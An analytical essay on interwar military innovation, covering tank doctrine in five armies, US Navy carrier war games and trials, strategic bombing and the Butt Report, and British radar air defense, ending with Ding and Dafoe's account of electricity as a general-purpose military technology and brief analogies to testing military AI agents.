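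The French also tried other tanks and formations. Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, credits General Jean-Baptiste Estienne, inspector of tanks from 1921 to 1927, with commissioning the prototypes that led to the heavy B1 tank. In October 1933 General Maxime Weygand began creating a "light mechanized division" in the cavalry, which the site calls the world's first standing armored division. The infantry didn't get its heavier armored divisions until early 1940, and their crews had little time to train together.

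The best-known dissenter was Charles de Gaulle, then a lieutenant colonel. In 1934 he published a proposal for a professional armored force of about 100,000 men. The politician Paul Reynaud took the idea to parliament the next year, but parliament rejected it.

France is a useful test because both Posen and Kier claim to explain it. By 1935 all the conditions that should lead to civilian intervention on Posen's account were in place. Germany was rearming openly, de Gaulle was available as the maverick, and Reynaud had taken up the cause, yet French doctrine barely changed. Posen can reply that Reynaud was not in the government and that the ministers in office left doctrine to the generals. That fits his claim about what happens without intervention, but it doesn't explain why such a frightened government didn't intervene.

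Kier explains France's rejection of de Gaulle's plan better than Posen does. The plan required a professional army, which many French politicians, especially on the left, saw as a danger to the republic. Parliament had also cut conscript service to one year in 1928, and Kier blames that change for the army's defensive plans.

But Kier's explanation does not easily fit what happened next. In 1935 the government extended service to two years, largely because the low birth rate of the First World War was about to shrink the intake. If short service had kept the army on the defensive, the change should have prompted some rethinking, but the manual of 1936 shows very little. Kier could reply that assumptions outlive the law that shaped them, which is plausible but makes the theory harder to test. The light mechanized division is a problem for both theories. Weygand launched it without civilian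 pressure, in the same army and under the same conscription law that supposedly ruled out such units. It may have succeeded because the cavalry used it for screening and reconnaissance, which cavalrymen already did.

The methodical battle worked badly against an enemy who moved faster than the French could send orders. How much it contributed to the defeat is less clear. Small Wars Journal's *A Policy of Defeat* lists doctrine as one of six commonly given reasons, along with defeatism and the poor training of reserves. The French had also sent their best mobile forces into Belgium, and a sound doctrine would not have brought them back in time.

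The methodical battle was a kind of precaution, since French officers wanted to stop half-trained men from dying in uncoordinated attacks. Official manuals, a sympathetic officer corps and the memory of more than a million dead supported it, and it lasted until the army collapsed. When a precaution lasts a long time, that is evidence that the organization has absorbed it deeply, but it may no longer fit the danger.

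### The United States

The American army had a separate Tank Corps in 1918. Congress abolished it in the National Defense Act of 1920 and assigned tanks to the infantry. From then on, the officers who wrote tank doctrine belonged to a branch that wanted tanks to help riflemen advance.

Dwight Eisenhower, then a young tank officer, had argued in an article that year for faster tanks with a larger role. He later recalled that the chief of infantry had told him his ideas were wrong and dangerous and that he should keep them to himself. The army assembled an experimental Mechanized Force in 1930, but General Douglas MacArthur dissolved it the following year and told each branch to mechanize in its own way. The cavalry then acquired its own tanks, which it called "combat cars" because the law reserved tanks for the infantry.

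O'Donnell connects this uncertainty to the tanks' designs. The M1 and M2 light tanks sacrificed armor and firepower for speed, which suited reconnaissance and exploitation but not fighting other tanks. American light tanks later proved no match for German Panzer IIIs and IVs in North Africa. The army created a unified Armored Force only in July 1940, weeks after the fall of France.

The 1920 law was only part of the problem. The Dupuy Institute's *U.S. Army Doctrine and Future Warfare* summarizes the view of the RAND researcher David Johnson, who also blames conservative organizational politics, misread technology and a refusal to consider what an enemy could do. Murray adds tight budgets, scattered posts that made large exercises difficult, and a promotion system that did nothing for talented reformers. He is more forgiving about the results, noting that the army was in major combat in North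 Africa two years and four months after its rearmament began, whereas the Germans had more than six years to prepare.

The law probably mattered most because it determined who could take part in the debate over how to use tanks. An infantry officer in 1925 could study how tanks should support infantry, but nobody was assigned to study what else tanks might do.

### The Soviet Union

Soviet officers started from a different problem. In the First World War, attackers had often broken into a trench line, but the defender then brought up reserves and closed the gap. Vladimir Triandafillov, Mikhail Tukhachevsky and others proposed striking the whole depth of the defense at once. Artillery and aircraft would hit the enemy's reserves and headquarters while infantry and tanks opened a gap. Mechanized formations would then drive through the gap into the rear before the defender could recover. They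 called this deep battle, or deep operations when whole armies carried it out.

The Red Army had the most complete written armored doctrine of the five armies. It formed its first mechanized corps in 1932, rehearsed the doctrine in large maneuvers and wrote it into its field regulations of 1936. It also had the factories to build thousands of tanks.

In June 1937 Stalin had Tukhachevsky shot, and the purge that followed killed or imprisoned a large part of the senior officer corps. The mechanized corps lasted until November 1939, when the leadership disbanded them, partly on the advice of officers who had seen small groups of tanks fail without infantry in the Spanish Civil War. Only three months earlier, Georgy Zhukov had used massed armor with infantry, artillery and aircraft to encircle a Japanese force at Khalkhin Gol in Mongolia.

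As O'Donnell writes, the purges undermined deep battle in practice, but the evidence from Spain also mattered because it gave the leadership a reason to disband the mechanized corps. The purges had removed most of the people who could have explained why Spain was a poor test. After France fell, Stalin's generals rushed to create the corps again. The Red Army owned more than 20,000 tanks when Germany invaded in June 1941, but the new corps were still short of trained crews, radios and trucks, and they lost most of their tanks within weeks.

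The Soviet case suggests that writing a rule into a manual may not protect it. Deep operations had an official text, dedicated units and years of exercises behind it, but the leadership still abandoned it once its defenders were dead and a plausible counterexample had appeared.

### Britain

The British army had a tested method of attack in 1918. Heavy guns silenced the enemy's artillery, and infantry and tanks then advanced behind a moving curtain of shellfire. This was still official doctrine after the war, but Colonel J. F. C. Fuller and Captain Basil Liddell Hart wanted to replace it. They argued that fast tanks should operate almost alone, because infantry would slow them down, and that they could drive into the enemy's rear and paralyze the headquarters there.

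In 1927 and 1928 the army tested such ideas with the Experimental Mechanized Force, which Kuo describes as the world's first fully mechanized combat brigade. In the main 1927 exercise, the force had to seize a piece of high ground before an infantry division and a horse cavalry brigade could reach it. The infantry marched overnight and got there first. In 1928 the same infantry division, this time with some tanks, armored cars and extra artillery, fought the force to a stalemate.

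The trials did not discourage the advocates. Liddell Hart complained that the umpires had used flags to represent anti-tank guns, even though real guns were expensive, and concluded that the force had failed because it contained too much besides tanks. Field Marshal George Milne, the head of the army, told the troops in 1927 that they were working on "absolutely the right lines". In fairness to both, the trials were a poor measure of what better tanks could do, because vehicles had broken down or were unsuitable. But that should have led Milne to suspend judgment instead of endorsing the approach.

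A trial in 1934 had a similar result. Colonel George Lindsay led a mixed Mobile Force of tanks, infantry and artillery against an unmechanized division. The division got behind his force and blocked its retreat with mines and anti-tank guns. The Royal Tank Corps blamed Lindsay's leadership. As a result, support shifted from the mixed division that Lindsay favored to Percy Hobart's concept of an independent tank brigade. The army's last prewar design for an armored division had only one infantry battalion, while four later became standard.

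Rosen's theory of promotion fits this case. British tank officers had their own permanent corps from 1923, so their careers did not depend on the infantry. That helped their ideas last, but it also gave the people judging the trials a stake in the outcome.

### Kuo's theory of harmful innovation

For decades the usual account, which came largely from Liddell Hart, was that conservative generals had stifled the tank pioneers and that Britain lost battles as a result. Historians began to challenge this account in the 1980s. Kuo goes further and argues that the British lost battles partly because the pioneers' ideas had prevailed.

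He starts with the gap between what a government asks a military service to do and what it funds. If commitments grow or resources shrink, but not both, he calls the gap an undermatch and expects fairly careful, incremental change. If both happen, he calls it a "wicked mismatch". Officers then fear for their service's future and become receptive to radical proposals for doing more with less. They overrate weak evidence, dismiss critics too quickly, and give up old capabilities to fund the new one before they know whether it works. In war, the service finds that the new method is not enough on its own, but by then it has forgotten how to use the old ones.

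Interwar Britain fits the description of a wicked mismatch well. The empire had grown from about a fifth of the world's land to a quarter, but the army shrank from 3.5 million men at the Armistice to 350,000 two years later. From 1919 the cabinet told the services to assume there would be no great war for ten years. Fuller's claim that one division of a remodeled army would be worth four or more existing ones must have been very attractive to generals in that position.

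Kuo classes Germany as an undermatch. Its army was poor, but it had one main task and a government that shared its aims, and it never believed that clever methods could replace rearmament. It therefore fitted tanks into its existing methods instead of adopting new ones. The classification is debatable, since an army of 100,000 men facing France and Poland could easily have felt it was in crisis. Kuo also says the German case is not a direct test of his theory, which does not predict whether innovation in an undermatch will succeed.

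The evidence on results comes from the desert war in Libya and Egypt between February 1941 and November 1942. At the start of almost every battle, the British had more infantry, tanks and artillery than the Germans and Italians. They also had the kind of open terrain that Fuller and Liddell Hart had imagined. Yet they repeatedly lost, or won with terrible losses. Rommel lured British tanks onto his anti-tank guns and saved his own tanks for weaker targets. British artillery could have suppressed those guns, but it was usually deployed elsewhere and had no standard technique for supporting fast tanks.

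British infantry suffered as well. At the first battle of El Alamein in July 1942, it took its objectives at night, but its supporting tanks and guns failed to arrive, and German armor destroyed whole brigades at dawn.

British performance improved in the second half of 1942 as commanders brought back the methods of 1918. Before the second battle of El Alamein, General Bernard Montgomery spent nearly two months retraining the army for a rehearsed attack by infantry and artillery. He predicted a battle of 10 to 12 days and told the medical services to expect 13,000 casualties. The battle lasted 12 days, and the army suffered 13,110 casualties.

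That last battle is weaker evidence than it looks, because by October 1942 Montgomery also had roughly twice as many men and tanks as Rommel, including new American Shermans, and Rommel was desperately short of fuel. Kuo accepts that no single cause decides a battle. The way the British lost their tanks in the earlier battles supports his argument better, since interwar critics had warned about exactly this danger from anti-tank guns. Commanders on both sides made the same diagnosis at the time. Rommel noted that British armored divisions, unlike his own, consisted entirely of armor, and Field Marshal Claude Auchinleck blamed the defeat at Gazala partly on poor cooperation between tanks and the other arms.

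Kuo also considers rival explanations. Lack of money does not fully explain British weakness, because German officers had even less experience with real tanks. Kier attributes the weakness to an officer culture that prized ceremony over technical skill, but every head of the British army between the wars accepted mechanization and argued mainly about its pace. Kuo's dissertation, *Military Magic*, extends the theory to American strategic air forces before the Korean War and to the Army's pentomic division.

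If Kuo is right, the organizations most eager to adopt a new technology may also be the least able to judge it. Applying this to AI agents is a fairly direct inference. A headquarters that takes on more work with fewer officers and relies on agents to make up the difference is in something like a wicked mismatch. Its officers could forget how to do that work themselves before anyone learns whether the agents can do it alone.

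### Cases chosen by their outcome

Scholars study these five armies because of the German breakthrough in May 1940. Murray warns that historians who work back from such an event easily pick out the decisions that led to it, but tend to leave out the arguments and accidents. *The Technology Triad* (Sickler, 2021) is a dissertation that builds a model of innovation from the American armor case. Sickler writes that the project began with a general's remark that interwar armor was the exemplar of military innovation. A case chosen as an exemplar is unlikely to be typical.

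How successful each doctrine seems also depends on when it is judged. In 1940 the German approach looked brilliant and the Soviet one was in ruins. By the summer of 1944 the Red Army was destroying German armies with operations much like the ones Tukhachevsky's circle had described. Murray notes that German forces, built for a war in Central Europe, lacked the logistics and intelligence for a global one. If the Meuse crossings had failed, as they nearly did, historians might now praise the methodical battle for its prudence.

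The five cases aren't independent either. The Americans and the Soviets both reorganized their armor in the summer of 1940 because they had watched France fall. There are also more plausible causes, such as threat, money, conscription law, branch politics and a dictator's suspicions, than there are armies to compare, so it is hard to tell which causes mattered.

The cases can still refute general claims, because one good counterexample is enough. Similar tanks did not produce similar doctrines, and the side with more tanks lost. Field trials did not settle the argument in Britain, since the losing side could explain the results away. If Kuo's reading of the desert war is even roughly correct, innovation does not always make an army better. But these cases do not show how often innovation does harm, or how often a precaution that reformers dismissed proved necessary. Estimating those rates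 would require a sample of everything armies tried between the wars, including the many ideas that never reached a famous battle.

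## What did interwar aviation show about testing ideas before war?

While British tank advocates were explaining away their trials, the U.S. Navy was testing aircraft carriers, and its officers learned much more from the results. The U.S. Army's airmen developed their doctrine largely in a classroom. It called for strategic bombing, meaning attacks on an enemy's economy rather than its forces in the field. The Navy and the Army's airmen both used their doctrines in war in the 1940s. Britain adds two more cases: a navy that lost control of its aircraft to a new air force, and an air defense system that officers and scientists began rehearsing before its radar was ready.

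### War games at Newport

After the First World War, Admiral William Sims, who had commanded American naval forces in European waters, ran the Naval War College. He adapted its war games, in which students commanded miniature fleets against each other, to explore new technology. Murray writes that the students tried to find the point at which ideas failed, and made little effort to confirm what they already believed. Captain Harris Laning, who headed the tactics department, let them use aircraft fairly freely, as long as the planes did only what aviators said real ones could do.

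The players' main discovery was that carriers deliver damage differently from battleships. Battleships fire more or less continuously and can shift their fire to the surviving enemy ships. The college's analysts described this kind of fight with the N-square law, under which a fleet's combat power is proportional to the square of its number of ships. If ten ships fight eight identical ones, the larger side can in theory sink all eight and have six left, because 10² − 8² = 6². By contrast, a carrier's striking power arrives in a single pulse, when its aircraft reach the target. The pulse's effect is proportional to the number of aircraft in it, and a carrier that the enemy hits first may not deliver one.

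It followed that a carrier should launch as many aircraft as possible at once, and that they should attack the enemy's carriers first. In a war game at the end of 1923, the American side had five carriers and launched 200 aircraft, which damaged the opposing carriers and a battleship. The real U.S. Navy had one carrier at the time, the experimental USS *Langley*, a converted coal ship.

Friedman's *Winning a future war* (2017), based on all the surviving games of the college's senior course, credits gaming with several other insights. Players lost aircraft so fast that the Navy planned to train large numbers of pilots. They also found that bombs would often put flight decks out of action, so the Navy sought decks that crews could repair quickly at sea. By the early 1930s the rules relaxed some of the limits of existing aircraft, to give a sense of what planes might do within a few years.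 This was a sensible way to test ideas about a technology that was improving quickly, though many officers in the fleet thought it made the games artificial.

### Trials on the *Langley*

Captain Joseph Reeves studied at Newport and then ran its tactics department before taking command of the battle fleet's aircraft squadrons in 1925, with the *Langley* as his flagship. He began by telling the pilots in a lecture that their command "lacks a coordinated set of tactics", according to the naval history blog Naval Gazing (2025).

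The *Langley* then carried about a dozen aircraft and a few utility planes. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Covered Wagon*, an official history of the ship, explains that the bottleneck was the slow elevator and crane that moved planes between the main deck and the flight deck. Reeves kept the planes on the flight deck instead, in what became known as a deck park. Pilots then had to land with other aircraft parked ahead of them, so his crews developed crash barriers to stop a plane that missed the arresting wires. They also learned to refuel and rearm aircraft faster.

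With these changes the *Langley* could carry 34 to 36 aircraft on the flight deck and six below. Murray, following Rosen, instead counts the aircraft the ship could operate in simulated combat, and says that number rose from 14 to 48 in a single year. On either count, capacity roughly tripled without a new ship. In an exercise in April 1928, the ship launched 35 aircraft in seven minutes for a mock attack on Pearl Harbor.

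Some experienced aviators thought Reeves's methods were dangerous, and accidents on the flight deck were fairly common. The *Langley*'s crews introduced many precautions over these years. A landing signal officer guided each pilot's approach, colored jerseys identified each crewman's job, and nets along the edge of the deck caught men who had to jump clear. Commander Kenneth Whiting, the ship's first executive officer, had every landing filmed.

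Navies still use versions of most of these precautions, probably because they helped crews work faster as well as more safely. A signal officer who turns away a bad approach prevents a crash that would close the deck to every plane behind it, so even someone who cared only about speed had a reason to want a signal officer.

### Fleet Problem IX

The Navy tested the results of the Naval War College's games in its annual large-scale exercises, the Fleet Problems. The first four had no actual carrier, according to MacDonald's *Flattops in the War Games*. The carrier *Langley* joined in March 1925. The college's ideas shaped the exercises, its instructors often served as umpires, and the exercises' results went into the next year's games and rules.

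In the best-known exercise, held in January 1929, one fleet had to disable the Panama Canal and the other had to defend it. Two large new carriers, the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga*, took part. According to Naval History and Heritage Command's *Fleet Problem IX*, the attackers' plan came about partly by accident. Their commander, Admiral William Pratt, did not have enough fuel to send all his destroyers on a long detour, so Reeves proposed sending the *Saratoga* with a single cruiser. At 5:48 on the morning of 26 January, the carrier began launching 70 planes from within 140 miles of the canal. They surprised the defenders, and the umpires ruled that two sets of locks had been destroyed.

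The *Saratoga* fared much worse. Battleships found it in the fog and "sank" it soon after the launch, and a submarine then "sank" it again. The exercise was also not very rigorous. Battleships caught the *Lexington* at close range, but the umpires spared it to keep it in play. A defending cruiser that had been ordered to change sides kept reporting to its old commander, against the rules.

Officers could therefore draw different conclusions. Admiral Henry Wiley, who commanded the whole fleet, worried about the danger to the carriers, while Pratt thought disabling the canal was worth the loss of one. Neither view was foolish, and carriers proved both powerful and fragile in 1942. Both admirals accepted the result and disagreed only about what it meant.

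### Careers for naval aviators

Rear Admiral William Moffett ran the Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics from its creation in 1921 until his death in 1933. The bureau's powers included buying aircraft, drawing up the aviation budget, and controlling the training and to some degree the promotion of aviators (Hone, Friedman and Mandeles, *Innovation in Carrier Aviation*, 2011). In the mid-1920s Congress also required that the commanders of carriers, seaplane tenders and naval air stations be aviators, so a young officer could now expect flying to lead to a command.

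The law created an immediate problem because hardly any aviators were senior enough to command a large ship. The Navy solved it with a short course that qualified older officers, including Reeves, as "naval aviation observers" without making them pilots. This gave aviation senior allies who already had standing among battleship officers, while the younger pilots gained seniority.

Van Tol (1997), in *Military Innovation and Carrier Aviation*, adds that most aviators continued to serve ordinary tours aboard ship, so their colleagues still saw them as naval officers. Moffett's twelve years in one post also let him protect people like Reeves from interference. He accepted a high rate of damage to aircraft in training, a risk that a chief expecting to leave in two years might not have taken.

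This is the mechanism of Rosen's promotion theory. But the aviators could not have learned how to use a carrier from a secure career path alone, just as British tank officers did not learn how to use a tank from one.

### What the peacetime tests missed

Friedman argues that war gaming made an enormous and perhaps decisive contribution to victory in the Pacific. Jones (2026), in *Strategic Adaptation Under Fire*, is more skeptical. Official doctrine still centered on battleships in 1941, and in 1939 Admiral Ernest King still warned against using carriers for sustained strikes. Carriers became the Navy's main offensive weapon largely because Japan had disabled the battleships at Pearl Harbor.

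The Navy had also done little to work out how several carriers should fight together. Van Tol finds no record that Newport gamed the question in the 1930s and calls this puzzling, since Reeves commanded the fleet in the middle of the decade. In the battles around Guadalcanal in 1942, American carriers operated singly or in loose pairs, without a common defensive doctrine, and the Navy lost the *Wasp* and the *Hornet*. It issued a new Pacific Fleet doctrine in mid-1943 and had a mature system for massed carriers by early 1944. By then commanders had partly moved away from sending aircraft in single pulses, Newport's important discovery, toward keeping a continuous flow of them over the target.

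Friedman and Jones are partly answering different questions. By 1941 the games and trials had shown the Navy how to run a carrier and why the number of aircraft mattered, and the payoff came at Midway in June 1942, when three American carriers operated as many aircraft as four Japanese ones. The tests had not shown it how to run a fleet of carriers, which it had never owned. (Van Tol's article is based on an earlier study by Hone, Friedman and Mandeles, so the agreement among these writers counts for less than it seems to.)

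### The Royal Navy without its own aircraft

Britain led the world in carrier aviation in 1918. That July, seven fighters took off from HMS *Furious* and destroyed two Zeppelins in their shed at Tondern, and in September the Royal Navy commissioned HMS *Argus*, the first ship with a full-length flight deck. But in April the government had merged the navy's air service with the army's to form the Royal Air Force. The RAF controlled the aircraft on British carriers until the government decided in 1937 to return them to the navy.

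Van Tol traces most of Britain's later weakness to this decision. Officers who had experimented with carrier strikes moved to the RAF, where career success depended on believing in the strategic bomber, so the navy lost the people who might have become a British Moffett or Reeves. The RAF paid for every naval aircraft from its own budget, so it opposed putting more planes on carriers. The navy could argue its case only to an often hostile Air Ministry, whereas American officers could also go to Congress and the press.

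The RAF was only one cause. The Royal Navy already owned several early carriers and could not afford to replace them, so it drew lessons from ships with small air groups. British admirals were also confident that aircraft were for finding the enemy fleet and directing the battleships' guns. Van Tol thinks they were too sure of this to look for alternatives, and the Royal Navy had no equivalent of Newport to make them question it.

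British naval aviation still had some successes. In November 1940, 21 obsolescent biplanes from HMS *Illustrious* put three Italian battleships out of action in the harbor at Taranto. British carriers in the Mediterranean were also the first to combine radar warning with officers who directed fighters by radio, a method the U.S. Navy tested and adopted in 1941. After the war, with its aircraft back under its own control, the Royal Navy developed the steam catapult, the angled flight deck and the mirror landing aid before the Americans did. Hone and colleagues point out that by 1946 the Bureau of Aeronautics and the Naval War College had lost many of the functions that had made them useful between the wars. This reversal suggests that institutions mattered more than national talent, although jet aircraft had also changed the problems both navies faced.

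### The theory of precision bombing

American army airmen developed their doctrine at the Air Corps Tactical School. Its instructors argued that a modern economy is an "industrial web" in which factories depend on each other for parts, power and transport, so an air force could paralyze a country by destroying a few well-chosen points. Haywood Hansell, one of the instructors, later recalled a favorite example, in which a flood in Pittsburgh stopped a plant that made a specialized spring for propellers, and the shortage held up aircraft production across the country.

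The rest of the doctrine followed from this idea. To hit a single factory, a crew had to see it, so the bombers would attack by day. They would fly high to avoid anti-aircraft guns and rely on an advanced bombsight for accuracy. No fighter of the time could accompany them all the way, but the instructors thought the bombers would not need an escort, because they were fast and a tight formation could protect itself with its machine guns.

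Almost every step depended on an assumption nobody had tested under realistic conditions. Crews practised in clear weather without being shot at. In the early 1930s the newest American bombers were nearly as fast as the army's fighters, but that did not last. Murray adds that the airmen planned against a generic opponent rather than a particular country. They modelled the enemy's economy on America's, although Germany's had different weaknesses, and they assumed the enemy could not adapt.

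Claire Chennault, who taught fighter tactics at the school, warned that fighters could intercept bombers if a network of ground observers told them where to go. He didn't persuade his colleagues, and he retired in 1937. In December 1939 the RAF sent an unescorted formation of Wellington bombers to the German coast in daylight and lost 12 of the 22 that reached the area. American airmen could reply that the Wellington was more lightly armed than their own B-17 and flew lower. The Army's air forces didn't enter combat in Europe until 1942, so they had almost three years to study other people's experience. Murray judges that their doctrine had by then become dogma and that they dismissed that experience as irrelevant to American air power.

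### Schweinfurt

The Bavarian town of Schweinfurt made a large share of Germany's ball bearings, which nearly every machine needs, so it was the kind of target the school had described. On 17 August 1943 the U.S. Eighth Air Force sent 230 B-17s there and another 146 to an aircraft factory at Regensburg. Their escorts turned back for lack of fuel. German fighters and guns brought down 60 bombers, 36 of them from the Schweinfurt force. On 14 October the Eighth Air Force sent 291 bombers to Schweinfurt and lost another 60, along with about 600 men.

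If the Eighth Air Force had kept losing one bomber in five on each mission, only about one crew in ten would have survived ten missions, and a full tour was 25. It stopped sending bombers deep into Germany until early 1944, when it had enough long-range fighters, above all the P-51 Mustang, to escort them.

The Schweinfurt raids supported the theory of the industrial web little better than they supported the theory of the self-defending bomber. They cut ball-bearing production sharply for a time, but German industry used up its stocks, redesigned machines to need fewer bearings, bought some abroad and dispersed the factories. The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey found that the raids had no measurable effect on essential war production. But Murray says the school's ideas played a significant role in destroying the German war economy once commanders had adapted them to actual conditions. Attacks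 on oil and transport in 1944 did far more damage than the ball-bearing raids.

Nobody can find out in peacetime whether an economy will collapse under bombing. But the airmen could have tested many of the other links in their argument, such as whether fighters with good warning could catch a bomber formation or how accurately crews bombed through cloud. The untestable part of the theory probably made it easier to neglect these tests.

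### The Butt Report

The RAF had also gone to war believing in the bomber. Heavy losses soon drove it to attack mainly at night, when crews struggled to find their targets. For almost two years it judged the results largely by the crews' reports. In the summer of 1941 Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, had David Butt, a civil servant, check those reports. Butt compared them with more than 600 photographs that bombers had taken on 100 raids in June and July.

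He found that only one in three aircraft whose crews claimed to have attacked the target had come within five miles of it. That standard is generous, because a circle with a five-mile radius covers nearly 80 square miles. The proportion was two in three over the French ports but one in ten over the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, where haze and heavy defenses made navigation harder. On moonless nights it was one in fifteen. Of all the aircraft sent out, including those whose crews never claimed an attack, only about one in five came within five miles.

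Senior RAF officers objected, fairly, that the sample was small and the weather had been bad, but that could not explain a gap this large. The RAF also had earlier evidence of the problem. In exercises over Britain in the late 1930s, its bomber pilots had lost their way and made forced landings several hundred times.

The report helped speed up the introduction of radio navigation aids and, later, of specialist crews who marked targets for other crews. It also strengthened the case for choosing targets that were hard to miss. In February 1942 the Air Ministry ordered Bomber Command to concentrate on the morale of Germany's industrial workers, which in practice meant bombing cities, regardless of the moral and legal limits on doing so. The RAF's response shows that an honest measurement can lead an organization both to improve its methods and to lower its aims.

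### British air defense

The British air defense system shows that rehearsal could also work on land. In January 1935 a committee of scientists under Henry Tizard, a chemist and former First World War pilot, began looking for ways to stop bombers. Robert Watson-Watt, who ran a government radio laboratory, advised that radio waves might detect an aircraft but could not disable one. Air Marshal Hugh Dowding, then responsible for RAF research, insisted on seeing a demonstration before he would pay for the work. On 26 February Watson-Watt and his assistant Arnold Wilkins detected a bomber about eight miles away.

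Detection alone would have been of little use because it gave so little warning. Bombers flying at 200 miles an hour would arrive 24 minutes after radar picked them up 80 miles away. A Spitfire needed about ten of those minutes to climb to 20,000 feet, and before that somebody had to interpret the radar reports, choose a squadron and get the pilots into the air.

In 1936, before the radar stations were ready, Tizard persuaded the RAF to practise the last part of this sequence at Biggin Hill, an airfield near London. Bombers played the enemy, and ground staff received reports of their position, as they later would from radar. Controllers then worked out a course and radioed it to the fighters. They tried elaborate calculations before settling on a simple geometrical rule they could apply by eye. By the time the stations were ready, the RAF knew fairly well what it needed from radar.

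The finished system had about twenty coastal radar stations in 1939 to detect aircraft over the sea, and volunteers of the Observer Corps tracked aircraft once they had crossed the coast. The radar reports went to a filter room at Fighter Command's headquarters, where staff compared them and removed duplicates and errors. Operations rooms at each level of command showed the resulting tracks on map tables. Group commanders decided which squadrons to send up, and sector controllers directed them by radio until the pilots saw the enemy.

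The system still failed in the first week of the war. On 6 September 1939 controllers mistook British fighters for a raid, and Spitfires shot down two Hurricanes, killing one of the pilots. The exercises had prepared people to find aircraft quickly, but not to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones reliably. After the incident, the RAF hurried to fit its aircraft with radio sets that identified them to radar as friendly.

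Civilians probably did most to settle priorities and supply new ideas for this system, while officers turned those ideas into a working organization. Posen credits the system to civilian intervention, and scientists did supply the radar and press for the trials. In December 1937 Thomas Inskip, the minister who coordinated defense, also pushed the government to favor fighters over bombers, against the wishes of the air staff. But the RAF had inherited the basic plan of observers, telephone lines and control rooms from the defense of London in 1917 and 1918, and Dowding, who took over Fighter Command in 1936, was a senior officer rather than a maverick. Civilians didn't always help. Cherwell, then Professor Frederick Lindemann, sat on Tizard's committee and argued so persistently for other schemes, including aerial mines, that its leading members resigned in 1936 and the Air Ministry re-formed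 it without him.

### The case for and against a separate service

Armed forces now face the same choice over autonomous systems, and some have created separate commands for them. The interwar record suggests that a separate service protects a new technology from people who regard it as an accessory, because the service has its own budget and its officers can reach the top without changing specialty. The RAF could also put radar, observers and fighters under one commander, which would have been harder if the army and navy had each owned part of the system.

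Giving a new technology its own service mainly harms the uses that matter most to other services. The RAF had little reason to care about carriers, and the Royal Navy had few people left who could argue for them. A new service may also become attached to whichever doctrine justifies its existence. Van Tol thinks the RAF could not risk experimenting freely because its independence depended on strategic bombing.

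Being a separate service did not fully determine an air force's doctrine, though. The German Luftwaffe was also independent, but it developed close support for the army as well as strategic bombing. Murray attributes this to its careful study of the previous war. The American airmen who taught the doctrine of unescorted bombing were still part of the Army, but many wanted independence, and the theory that bombers could win a war on their own was a good argument for it. An organization campaigning for independence may have as much reason to avoid a test its doctrine could fail as one that has just become independent.

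The threat of separation can also be useful. In the 1920s, Army General Billy Mitchell campaigned for a single air force, and his claims that aircraft had made battleships obsolete forced naval aviators to prove what they could do at sea. Aviation stayed inside the Navy, but with its own bureau, budget and promotion path. That compromise produced better results at sea in this period than British separation did, although two navies are a small sample.

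### Carriers as an analogy for military AI

*How revisiting naval aviation's lessons can (and cannot) inform military AI innovation*, a 2023 opinion article by Daniels, draws three lessons for AI from this history. The U.S. Navy planned its experiments around fighting a specific enemy in a specific place, so Daniels advises the Pentagon to test AI in realistic scenarios involving China. Reformers such as Moffett succeeded because they knew how to work within a bureaucracy. Luck also mattered, since the Navy was not guaranteed a leader like Moffett, and the loss of battleships at Pearl Harbor forced it to rely on carriers.

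The failure of the Tactical School's generic enemy supports the first lesson, but the Navy's games were less specific than Daniels implies. Van Tol reports that American officers knew so little about Japanese carrier aviation that they usually gave Japan's side the same characteristics as their own. The officers knew the geography of the Pacific much better, and they based many of their conclusions on the distances, the lack of bases and the need to refuel at sea. Realistic conditions may therefore matter more than a detailed picture of the enemy.

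Daniels also explains where the analogy fails. A carrier is one kind of ship in one service, whereas AI has uses in every service, and a system that works in one setting may not work in another. He expects any transformation to come from particular combinations, such as AI with cyber operations, rather than from AI alone. In 2023 the Pentagon's lead AI office was at the policy level, but the individual services were to build and test most of the applications. Private companies also lead AI development, so the armed forces have much less control over it than the Bureau of Aeronautics had over naval aviation.

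The method used at Newport may apply to AI agents better than the conclusions reached there. A brigade testing its logistics agent could have a few officers play the enemy and slip false fuel reports into the data, then see whether anyone notices before the resupply request goes out. It could also assume better technology than exists, as Newport did, and ask whether officers would still read the requests carefully if the agent were wrong only once in a thousand times. Both tests would be easy enough to repeat whenever the agent changed.

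## Does a general-purpose technology follow the same path as a single weapon?

Historians can say roughly when a navy settled on a doctrine for aircraft carriers, but nobody can do this for electricity, because it reached armed forces through dozens of uses over more than half a century. Ding and Dafoe argue that the main theories of military innovation deal mostly with relatively narrow technologies, such as carriers and nuclear weapons, and so miss how electricity changed war. They expect the same theories to mislead people about AI.

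Most of those theories explain adoption by how well one innovation fits a force's budget, culture and organization. Ding and Dafoe accept this for individual uses of electricity, such as the searchlight or the radio. But each use also required electricians, equipment and power, which came mainly from the civilian economy. They call the combined change a "general-purpose military transformation" and argue that it works through many applications at once, takes decades, and benefits the force partly by making the industry that supplies it more productive.

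### Electricity in war

People in the late nineteenth century expected electricity to produce a decisive weapon. In 1911 an American magazine predicted that by 1950 invisible currents would blow up ammunition stores and make guns obsolete. Armed forces instead got searchlights to guard harbors, telephones, radio and electric firing circuits for guns. On the dreadnought, a new type of battleship that Britain introduced in 1906, electrical communications and range finders let officers direct the heavy guns centrally at long range. A staff that had written its doctrine around a decisive electrical weapon would have prepared for the wrong use of electricity.

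Delays were long even where the use was obvious. The U.S. Navy could have begun adopting radio in 1899 but took another 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship. This familiar bureaucratic explanation covers only one of electricity's many uses.

The indirect gains came through factories, where electric motors made mass production easier. American industry built more than 250,000 aircraft during the Second World War, more than Britain and Germany combined. It is hard to determine how much of this was due to electricity, because the United States also had more workers and fuel, and its factories were not bombed.

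Ding and Dafoe compare Britain with Russia before and during the First World War to show that civilian industry matters. Russia's army tried hard to electrify. It trained scientists, subsidized manufacturers and developed electric mines good enough that Japan sent a delegation to study them in 1877. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and few skilled workers, and in 1914 one of its two armies at Tannenberg had only 25 telephones. The Germans read its radio messages and captured about 100,000 men. Russia did much better with submarines, which needed only a small group of specialists, so Ding and Dafoe infer that general backwardness cannot explain its failure with electricity.

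The comparison between submarines and electricity is imperfect because submarines ran on electric batteries when submerged. Russia could evidently master a demanding electrical application if a few experts were enough. The claim about delay is also partly true by definition. Ding and Dafoe date the end of the transformation to when the technology has spread across a wide range of military uses, so a technology with more uses will almost automatically take longer. Individual applications could still arrive early. Russian electric mines damaged two British ships during the Crimean War in the 1850s.

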